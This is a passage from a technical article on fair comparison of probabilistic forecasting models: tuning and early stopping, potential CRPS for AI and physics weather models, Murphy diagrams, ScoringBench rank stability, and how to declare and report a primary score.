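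In the main comparison, the integrated Brier scores of all six methods lay between 0.1519 and 0.1557, a range of 0.0038. Tuning DeepHit on a different score changed its integrated Brier score by 0.0094, more than twice that range. On Antolini's concordance, DeepHit came last with 0.626, and a neural network called DeSurv came first with 0.679. The retuned DeepHit reached 0.683, which would have put it first, but the comparison would have been unfair because the other tuned methods had been selected for the integrated Brier score. These results come from one dataset with five test folds, and the gap between 0.683 and 0.679 is well within the noise.

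### Early stopping

Sierra and colleagues trained their neural networks for a fixed 300 epochs and used the validation data only to choose hyperparameters by the integrated Brier score. In a separate test, they allowed early stopping based on each network's own loss on the validation data, so the selection depended on both that loss and the integrated Brier score.

DeepHit's integrated Brier score worsened from 0.1557 to 0.1633, while its Antolini concordance rose from 0.626 to 0.669. The tuning experiment showed the same trade-off, and the cause is probably the same, since the ranking penalty in DeepHit's loss now influenced how long it trained. DeSurv's average integrated Brier score worsened from 0.1519 to 0.1837, but its median over the five folds worsened only from 0.1521 to 0.1564. One or two bad folds must account for most of the change in the average, so this is weak evidence that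 early stopping generally harms DeSurv.

In a larger experiment, *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated choosing a checkpoint from ending the run. They trained classifiers, which predict a category, using small networks on 26 tables of data and a larger network on two image collections, with three training losses. For each run, they compared the checkpoint that a validation measure selected with the checkpoint from the whole run that scored best on the test data.

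No validation measure was best in every setting. When every run was trained to the end, selecting the checkpoint by the target measure, such as accuracy, often did as well as or better than selecting it by a loss. When the same measure was also used to stop training early, the ranking of the measures changed in several settings, and selecting by the target measure could do worse. Using the training loss as the validation measure helped only under some conditions.

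One reason may be that accuracy changes only when a prediction switches category, so it can stay flat for many epochs while the probabilities improve, and training then stops too early. MAE would have a similar weakness as a stopping rule for a model that predicts distributions. If the median settles before the spread does, MAE stops improving and training ends with a poor spread. NLL can also stop training too early, because a few overconfident misses in the validation data can raise its average while most forecasts are still improving.

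If the computing budget allows, it is safer to train for a fixed length, save the checkpoints and choose among them with the declared measure.

### Weather models trained on squared error

The competing models so far could all be tuned for the same score, but in weather forecasting some can't be. AI models such as Google's GraphCast learn from decades of past weather by minimising squared error, and their evaluations have mostly used RMSE. Their main physics-based competitor, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), computes the weather from physical laws and isn't trained to minimise a score.

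This gives the AI models an advantage that has nothing to do with knowledge of the weather. Training on squared error pushes an AI model towards reporting the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, given the inputs both models have, tomorrow's temperature follows Normal(15, 2). A model that reports the mean, 15, has an expected RMSE of 2, while one that always reports one degree too high has 2.24, although anyone who knew about this bias could subtract the extra degree and get an equally good forecast.

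Announcing the measure in advance, the usual solution, doesn't remove this advantage, because only one side can optimise for it. Gneiting and colleagues proposed the potential CRPS for such cases. (Their simulation with four forecasts, described earlier, showed that it ignores which number a model reports.) It has two steps:

1. Convert each model's single numbers into distributions by the same automatic method, using the evaluation data themselves.
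2. Compute the average CRPS of those distributions.

The conversion assumes only that a higher forecast never comes with a lower outcome distribution. For example, suppose a model forecasts 8, 9, 11 and 12 minutes for four bus rides, and the rides take 10, 9, 14 and 13 minutes.

For each threshold, the method orders the rides from lowest forecast to highest and marks each one 1 if it lasted no longer than the threshold and 0 if it lasted longer. It treats these marks as probabilities of a short ride, which must not rise as the forecast rises, so it averages neighbours that break this rule. At 9 minutes the marks are 0, 1, 0, 0, and averaging gives 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0. At 10 minutes they are 1, 1, 0, 0, and nothing needs to change. At 13 minutes they are 1, 1, 0, 1, and averaging gives 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5. At 14 minutes all four are 1.

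The two low forecasts each become an even chance of 9 or 10 minutes, and the two high forecasts each become an even chance of 13 or 14. Each ride then has a CRPS of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the potential CRPS is 0.25 minutes. Without the model, a forecast giving all four durations equal probability would have a CRPS of 1.125 minutes.

Doubling every forecast, to 16, 18, 22 and 24, raises the RMSE from 1.9 to 8.7 minutes but leaves the potential CRPS at 0.25, because the order of the forecasts is the same. The potential CRPS is 0 only if the outcomes never fall as the forecasts rise and equal forecasts always have equal outcomes. It can't exceed the score of the forecast that ignores the model.

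Gneiting and colleagues applied this measure to global forecasts for 2020 of sea-level pressure, temperature and wind speed, made one to ten days ahead. When all models started from the same estimate of the current weather, GraphCast beat the ECMWF model on every variable at every lead time. Pangu-Weather, another AI model, generally beat the ECMWF model on pressure and wind but lost to it on temperature. GraphCast's lead in RMSE is therefore not only a result of its training loss. The measure doesn't inherently favour AI models either, because physics models scored clearly better on forecasts from an older benchmark, published in 2020.

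The starting data also mattered. Some versions of the AI models start from a reconstruction of past weather that also uses observations from the following hours, which a real-time forecaster would not have. When the researchers compared these versions with the ECMWF model, the temperature ranking depended on which estimate of the weather they treated as the truth.

The conversion uses the outcomes it is scored on, which makes every model score better than it should. The researchers expected this to be offset because real forecasting systems use more information than one number per place and time. To check, they compared the ECMWF model's potential CRPS with the actual CRPS of ECMWF's operational ensemble, a set of many simulations. The two agreed closely, with the potential CRPS slightly too good one day ahead and too poor at seven and ten days. The method needs at least several hundred cases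 per location. It also judges each place and variable separately, so it can't show whether a forecast map is physically consistent.

Gneiting and colleagues think that matching the training loss to the evaluation measure matters much less for models that predict distributions, because the true distribution gives the best expected value of every strictly proper score. This argument is good for large models with plenty of data. The survival results are a reason for caution elsewhere, and in the spread example the mismatch raised the CRPS by 4%.

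### Potential CRPS for extremes

In the study of extremes described earlier, Biegert and colleagues used this conversion with the threshold-weighted CRPS. GraphCast beat the ECMWF model on monthly record highs and lows for every variable and lead time. For values above the 99th percentile of past weather, FuXi had the best score in 28% of the combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26% and the ECMWF model in 19%.

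There is less evidence on records than the amount of data suggests. Each variable and lead time had about 20 million pairs of forecast and outcome, but only about one in 700 was a monthly heat record, and two thirds of the locations had none. The converted distributions contain only observed outcomes, so they give records no probability at those locations. Every model therefore scores exactly 0 there, and the comparison depends entirely on the remaining third.

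The researchers tested the conversion on new data by fitting it to 2018 and 2019 and applying it to 2020 for Pangu-Weather and the ECMWF model. The ranking of the two models largely stayed the same at the 1st and 99th percentiles. Scores worsened more as thresholds became more extreme, so the potential is harder to realise there.

A forecaster who reads the raw numbers may still prefer the ECMWF model for extremes, because the AI models forecast records less often. If an AI model often forecasts 36 degrees before a record of 40, a forecaster who knows this can issue a warning at 36 instead of waiting for a forecast of 40 and missing the event. In their parallel study of records in 2022, Biegert and colleagues attribute the difference in rankings mainly to such systematic errors rather than to a lack of information in the AI forecasts.

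### Making the comparison fair

Tuning every model on the same score is not enough if the final ranking uses a different one. In the earlier example with a mixture of calm and wild outcomes, we can add a rival model whose normal forecast is centred at 0.3 instead of 0. Its MAE is 1.150, against 1.117 for the forecast centred at 0, and changing its spread can't close that gap.

| Model | Spread tuned on | Spread | CRPS | NLL |
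|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0 | CRPS | 1.17 | 0.855 | 2.32 |
| Centre 0.3 | CRPS | 1.22 | 0.876 | 2.29 |
| Centre 0 | NLL | 1.84 | 0.891 | 2.03 |
| Centre 0.3 | NLL | 1.87 | 0.909 | 2.04 |

If both models are tuned and judged on the same score, the better-centred model wins, with 0.855 against 0.876 on CRPS and 2.03 against 2.04 on NLL. If the better-centred model is tuned on NLL and its rival on CRPS, the rival wins on CRPS, with 0.876 against 0.891. If both are tuned on CRPS and ranked by NLL, the rival also wins, with 2.29 against 2.32, because its wrong centre led to a slightly wider spread, and a wider spread improves NLL here.

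There are two fair procedures. For a comparison with a known purpose, the evaluator can declare one score in advance, and everyone tunes and is judged on it. A study that reports several scores should retune every model for each of them, as Dening and colleagues did, and compare CRPS results only among models tuned on CRPS. Retuning takes less compute than it seems to, because the builder can train each candidate once, save its validation predictions and select the best candidate under each score. But if the early stopping rule depends on the score, each score needs its own training runs.

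Both procedures need test data that was not used to make any choice. When many candidates are compared, the one that scores best on the validation data is partly lucky. If 20 candidates are equally good and their validation scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner will look better than it is by about 0.037 on average. Sierra and colleagues avoid this with nested cross-validation. An outer loop sets aside one fifth of the data for testing, an inner loop splits the rest into three parts to choose the settings, and this repeats until every fifth has been the test set once.

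Using one measure for the loss, the tuning and the final ranking favours methods built around that measure. Sierra and colleagues call this circular evaluation and accept it only if the conclusions are limited to what the measure covers. A model trained, tuned and ranked on MAE may well have the best median, but its spread has not been tested.

A report should therefore list each model's training loss, tuning score and stopping rule next to its results, and specify which version of a score was used when several exist. If a model comes from someone else, its tuning score may be unknown. The evaluator can then only say so, or readjust the spread of every model on the same validation data before comparing distributions.

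## Testing whether a ranking survives another measure, and reporting it

Even with fair tuning and plenty of test data, a ranking under one score may not hold under others. An evaluator who has saved the predictions can easily check by rescoring them, without retraining any models.

### Sweeping a family of scores

The energy scores suit this check because their exponent $\beta$ controls how heavily large misses count. For a point forecast, an exponent of 1 gives the absolute error and 2 the squared error. Landsgesell and colleagues try it on five toy models of the curve $\sin x$ between −3 and 3. These are the exact average scores:

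| Model | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 too high | 0.631 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Exact, but 2 too high between −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.077 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| 0.8 times the right value | 0.651 | 0.133 | 0.021 |
| The right curve, shifted sideways by 0.2 | 0.636 | 0.124 | 0.019 |
| Always 0 | 0.898 | 0.663 | 0.523 |

At an exponent near 0, every miss adds about 1 to the score whatever its size, so the score roughly measures how often a model is wrong. The model with the local bump is wrong on only one fifteenth of the range, so it ranks first by a wide margin. At higher exponents, its few large misses add more to the score than the other model's many small ones, and the model that is always slightly off ranks first.

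With these definitions, the lead changes at an exponent of 0.90. The paper reports the change at 1.07, which would fit a bump covering 4% of the range, but its definitions give 6.7%. With the smaller bump, the model that leads at lower exponents would also win on MAE, by 0.08 to 0.10. The MAE winner therefore depends on a few percent of the test cases, which computing MAE alone would not show.

The same sweep works for predictive distributions at any exponent between 0 and 2. If the ranking stays the same from 0.5 to 1.5, it doesn't depend much on how heavily the score weights large misses. The ranking may still change under NLL, which isn't in the family, so the comparison also needs NLL or a close relative.

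### Murphy diagrams

A sweep tries only some scores, but for a point forecast you can check all the suitable ones at once. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, by Ehm, Gneiting, Jordan and Krüger, gives the method. It proves that every measure consistent for a given quantile is a weighted sum of simple scores, one for each threshold $\theta$. For the median, the simple score is 0.5 if the threshold lies between the forecast and the outcome, and 0 otherwise.

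Each threshold $\theta$ stands for a user with a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a rider takes a taxi if the app's median forecast is above $\theta$ minutes. The simple score records whether the forecast led this rider to the wrong choice. A Murphy diagram plots the average simple score against $\theta$, with one curve per model.

Suppose two rides on the same route take 10 minutes and, in heavy traffic, 40 minutes. App P forecasts 14 and 40 minutes, and App Q forecasts 10 and 46. App P's curve is 0.25 between 10 and 14 minutes, App Q's is 0.25 between 40 and 46, and both are 0 elsewhere. Neither app is better for every rider, because App P misleads those with short time limits and App Q misleads those with long ones.

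MAE is twice the area under the curve, which gives 2 minutes for App P and 3 for App Q. The absolute error of the logarithms is also consistent for the median, but it weights each threshold by $1/\theta$, and App Q ranks first with 0.07 against App P's 0.17. A third app that forecast 12 and 40 minutes would have a curve that is never above App P's, so it would do at least as well as App P under every measure consistent for the median. The same holds whenever one forecast always lies between the other forecast and the outcome.

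For the mean, the simple score is the distance from the outcome to the threshold if the threshold lies between the forecast and the outcome, and zero otherwise. The paper explains it with an investor who can pay $\theta$ for an unknown return and does so if the forecast return exceeds $\theta$. The score is the money the investor loses, or misses out on, compared with someone who knew the return.

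For quantile forecasts, the curves change only at values that occur as forecasts or outcomes, so a finite number of thresholds is enough. Because the curves are averages over a sample, researchers comparing two methods of forecasting wind speed at a wind farm also plotted the difference between the curves with 95% confidence bands. The bands hold for one threshold at a time, so over hundreds of thresholds two equally good models will probably differ "significantly" somewhere.

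Each Murphy diagram covers one functional. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends the idea to expected shortfall (conditional value-at-risk), which has a consistent measure only when the forecaster also reports the matching quantile. Ehm and his co-authors say that checking every proper score for whole distributions is not feasible in general, but an evaluator can still draw one diagram for each of several quantile levels. A model with the lowest score at every level and threshold ranks first on CRPS and all its weighted versions, because they are sums of the simple scores plotted in these diagrams. It may rank lower on NLL, which isn't such a sum.

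### How much the order changes on ScoringBench

Landsgesell and colleagues published a large test of this kind with ScoringBench. The results of 8 September 2026 cover 51 models on 101 datasets, with at most 2,400 training rows and 600 test rows in each of five folds. The benchmark ranks the models on every dataset and then averages the ranks. The table gives the top three and some models that moved:

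| Model | Place on CRPS | Place on 90% interval score | Place on RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TabPFN-3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TabPFN-2.5, fine-tuned on a logarithmic relative of CRPS | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TabICLv2 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| TabPFN-2.5, fine-tuned on squared error | 14 | 18 | 5 |
| TabPFN-2.5, fine-tuned on the 90% interval score | 26 | 17 | 28 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 28 | 28 | 22 |
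| Forest diffusion flow | 41 | 50 | 34 |

The three leaderboards are very similar, although the researchers stress that the order depends on the score. The rank correlation is 0.98 between CRPS and RMSE and 0.97 between CRPS and the interval score. The rankings agree partly because of which models were compared. Twenty-one of the 51 are versions of TabPFN-2.5, and most of the older methods do worse than the pre-trained ones on every score.

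The largest disagreements make sense. The version fine-tuned on squared error does well on RMSE, and forest diffusion flow seems to predict the centre of the distribution much better than its spread. Conformal prediction is meant to fix intervals, but it made TabICLv2's worse. The plain model ranks fifth on the interval score and the adjusted one 32nd.

The gaps near the top are small. EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3 have mean ranks of 8.72 and 8.73 on CRPS, and the median CRPS values of the top three models are within about 1% of each other. Under the benchmark's significance test, mean ranks must differ by about eight to be significantly different, so roughly the first 20 models can't be distinguished from the leader.

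The benchmark also labels the size of each model's gap to the leader, and on CRPS the label is "negligible" for the first 39 models. This understates the gaps, because the calculation compares raw scores across datasets with different units and so measures each gap against the differences between datasets. For one version of XGBoost, the gap is labelled negligible even though its median CRPS is 26% higher than the leader's.

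None of the three leaderboards shows NLL, though ScoringBench uses a similar score, the density power divergence with its parameter set to 0.01. Landsgesell and colleagues found that scores based on the predicted density correlated more strongly with each other than with the energy scores, the family that includes CRPS. A second score from the same family is therefore a weak check on a ranking. CRPS and a density score make a better pair, as the Covid-19 and M5 re-rankings also suggest.

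### A rank correlation of 0.15

*Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (Merkle and Steyvers, 2013) ranked ten people who had forecast the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. The rank correlation between the Brier score and the logarithmic score was 0.15, which papers often cite to show how far two proper scores can disagree. The ranks printed in the paper give the same number.

The sample is small, and one person strongly affects the correlation. Forecaster 1 ranked third on the Brier score but last on the logarithmic score, because they often gave extreme probabilities and some were wrong. Without forecaster 1, the correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.38. The questions were also about yes-or-no events, so 0.15 doesn't estimate how much CRPS and NLL disagree about models that predict numbers.

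Their larger comparison is better evidence. It compared each of 624 people who had answered at least eight questions with the average of everybody's forecasts. On the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them. On another strictly proper score, which mainly penalizes low probabilities for events that then happen, it beat only 333, just over half. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it scored poorly when something did.

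Merkle and Steyvers then describe each score by the relative cost of a false alarm and a missed event. When they fixed this ratio, the rankings were much steadier, at least for ratios that weren't extreme. Choosing the costs therefore settles much of the choice of score, but not all of it. For example, the Brier and logarithmic scores both treat the two errors symmetrically, yet they are the pair with the correlation of 0.15.

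They also warn that some scores are strictly proper but almost flat over a wide range. In one of their examples, a forecaster who always says 50% gets practically the same score as one who always says 85%. So a change in ranking at the far end of a family of scores may be mostly noise.

*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) found, by Merkle and Steyvers' account, that the three rules gave highly correlated rankings of forecasters, but that a single forecaster could still move many places from one rule to another.

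### Is any default neutral?

Someone who doesn't know how people will use the forecasts would like a neutral score. There is a case for each of NLL, CRPS and MAE as the neutral one.

NLL is the only proper score that depends solely on the density the model gave to the observed outcome. Write such a score as $s(f(y))$, where $f$ is the model's density and $y$ is the outcome. For the score to be proper, the true density $g$ must minimise $\int g\,s(f)\,dy$ among all densities $f$ that integrate to 1. At the minimum, $g\,s'(g)$ must be the same constant at every point, so $s'(t)$ is proportional to $1/t$ and $s$ is a logarithm. NLL also ranks models the same way whatever unit $y$ is measured in.

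The gap in NLL also has a practical meaning in betting. Suppose one forecaster sets the odds from their forecast, and another spreads their whole wealth across the outcomes according to theirs. Each outcome multiplies the bettor's wealth by the ratio of the two densities, so the gap in NLL is the exponential growth rate of that wealth. A gap of 0.125 per ride means 13% growth per ride in the long run.

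For a yes-or-no event, a proper score is a weighted sum of the losses of users who each act once the probability passes some level $c$. Such a user loses $c$ on a false alarm and $1 - c$ on a missed event. The Brier score gives every $c$ the same weight. The logarithmic score weights them by $1/(c(1-c))$, so a user who acts at a probability of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one who acts at 50%. NLL for a number adds up logarithmic scores over a series of yes-or-no questions (is the ride longer than 10 minutes, and if so, longer than 15?), so it favours users who act on small probabilities.

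**CRPS** looks more even-handed, since it gives equal weight to every threshold and, at each threshold, to every $c$. But "every threshold equally" depends on the scale. If $v$ is an increasing function and the evaluator scores $v(y)$ instead of $y$, CRPS becomes

$$\int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\, v'(x)\, dx.$$

Computing CRPS after a change of scale gives a threshold-weighted CRPS on the original scale. With logarithms, the weight is $1/x$, which is why log-scale scores favour different epidemic models than scores on the original scale. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, prove a converse, that for any two positive weightings with the same total, some change of scale turns one into the other.

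Scoring speed instead of minutes reverses the ranking of Apps P and Q. A point forecast's CRPS is its absolute error, so App P wins in minutes, with a score of 2 against App Q's 3. Suppose the route is 6 kilometres long and we score the average speed. App P's forecast of 14 minutes for the 10-minute ride becomes 25.7 kilometres per hour instead of 36, a miss of 10.3. App Q's forecast of 46 minutes for the 40-minute ride becomes 7.8 instead of 9, a miss of 1.2. App Q now wins easily with the same forecasts, because an error of one minute changes the speed much more on a 10-minute ride than on a 40-minute one.

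**MAE** is the easiest to understand, which helps when the readers aren't statisticians. It depends on scale in the same way as CRPS, and it uses only the median, so it suits users who mind errors in both directions equally and don't care about the spread.

No measure is a neutral default, and there is no standard choice in practice either. Waghmare and Ziegel mention two public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgement Open, which uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, which uses the logarithmic score.

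CRPS is a reasonable default when the outcome has a natural unit and losses grow roughly in proportion to the error in that unit, as with minutes of waiting. NLL is a reasonable default when the unit is arbitrary or when a forecast that nearly rules out a possible event would be dangerous. Either choice assumes something about how errors affect the forecast's users, and the author should state that assumption.

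### Scores built from the decision

If the evaluator knows who will use the forecasts, they can skip the general scores and compute what the forecasts are worth to that user. For each case, they find the action with the best expected result according to the forecast, then record what that action earned or cost once the outcome is known. The average of these results is a proper score, because no forecast leads to better actions on average than the true distribution. For the shop with spare parts, this score is the pinball loss.

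Such a score is often not strictly proper. Two forecasts with the same 0.9 quantile lead the shop to stock the same amount, so they get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere.

Running the whole decision for every model can be slow, so Shahroudi and colleagues train a small neural network to imitate the result. The network learns an increasing function, applies it to the forecast samples and the outcome, computes CRPS on the new scale, and then stretches and shifts that score. By the result on changes of scale, this amounts to learning which thresholds matter for the decision. Every step keeps the score proper. In a test where they set the true weights, the network recovered them almost perfectly.

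In the realistic test, which uses real price data, a seafood distributor decides each month how much tuna to buy and pays to store what it doesn't sell. Kendall's tau measures how well the order of the scores matched the order of the real results, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. On two subsets of the test data, tau was −0.22 and 0.51 for plain CRPS, and 0.70 and 0.79 for the learned score.

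These figures compare the order of individual test cases. They show that the learned score tracks how well each month went, which is not quite the same as showing that it can pick out which of several models would earn the most. The months are also independent in this setup, with no stock carried over.

The method needs a decision that the evaluator can observe and enough recorded cases to train on, and those cases must resemble future ones. A public benchmark meets none of these conditions, because its models will serve people with different costs. Merkle and Steyvers similarly argue that nobody can state the utility function needed to derive a score when the setting is complex or there are several decision makers. Shahroudi and colleagues suggest that experts who know only roughly what matters choose the weights by hand, and that people who know nothing about the use fall back on standard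 scores. A threshold- or quantile-weighted CRPS is then often the most that a user can justify.

### Choosing the score after seeing the results

Authors who report several scores may lead with the one that flatters their model. For example, the three wrong models whose order changed with every measure could be bus apps. Rides follow Normal(10, 2), while App A forecasts Normal(10, 4), App B Normal(10, 1) and App C Normal(11, 2). Each company could truthfully advertise a first place, App A on MAE (tied with App B), App B on CRPS and App C on NLL.

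Significance tests don't solve this. With three independent measures and a 5% test on each, two equally good models have a 14% chance of at least one "significant" difference. Real measures are correlated, so the chance is somewhat lower but still above 5%.

Careless choices are probably more common than dishonest ones. *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 150 biomedical image analysis competitions. The organisers justified their choice of scores in 23% of the competitions and reported how they computed the ranks in 36%. They used at least ten different methods to turn several scores into one rank.

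A paper should declare one primary score, and the reason for it, before anyone sees the test results, and report the other scores as checks. Reporting only one score would also prevent picking a score to suit the results, but it would hide disagreements between scores. The primary score decides the ranking. The checks can't overturn it, but they can show who should not rely on it. The declaration should also specify the unit, any weights, and the method of averaging over datasets, since each of these can change the winner. Piérard and colleagues add that readers can't reliably infer preferences from a formula, so the reason should be stated in words. For example, "a late bus is nine times as bad for our riders as an early one" is clearer than a weight function.

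Gneiting argues that forecasters should be told which measure will be used to score them. Landsgesell and colleagues extend this argument to predictive distributions, because a team with limited data needs to know whether the tails or the centre will affect the score most.

### A results table and a statement

Suppose an evaluator tests Apps A, B and C on 400 rides, having declared CRPS as the primary score, and that the averages come out at their expected values. The table could look like this, with lower scores better:

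| App | CRPS, minutes (primary) | Gap to first, with 95% interval | NLL | MAE of the median, minutes | Rides inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.22 | – | 2.92 | 1.60 | 59% |
| C | 1.27 | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.11) | 2.24 | 1.79 | 86% |
| A | 1.31 | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.15) | 2.43 | 1.60 | 99.9% |

The intervals come from the paired differences, ride by ride. The last column isn't a score, since a very wide forecast would always do well on it, but it explains why NLL disagrees with CRPS. The statement under the table could read:

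> We declared CRPS in minutes as the primary score before the test, because our riders lose time in proportion to the error and we don't know their other costs. All three apps forecast the same 400 rides, none of which were in their training data. The suppliers did not tell us which score they tuned on. We computed every score from the exact normal distributions. App B ranks first on CRPS. Its lead over App A is larger than the noise, but its lead over App C is not. App B ranks last on NLL because its forecasts are much too narrow, with only 59% of rides falling inside its 90% intervals. Riders who use only the central forecast can choose App B, but App C is the better choice for those who need to know how late the bus might be.

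If a model outputs samples or quantiles, the statement of the ranking also has to include their number, the CRPS estimator, and the method used to obtain a density for NLL. If the evaluation covers several datasets, the statement has to include the averaging method and the baseline.

Publishing the individual predictions and outcomes with the table is worth the small effort. A bus company that has to plan for breakdowns can then score the models on the same 400 rides with its own measure, even one the evaluator didn't consider.
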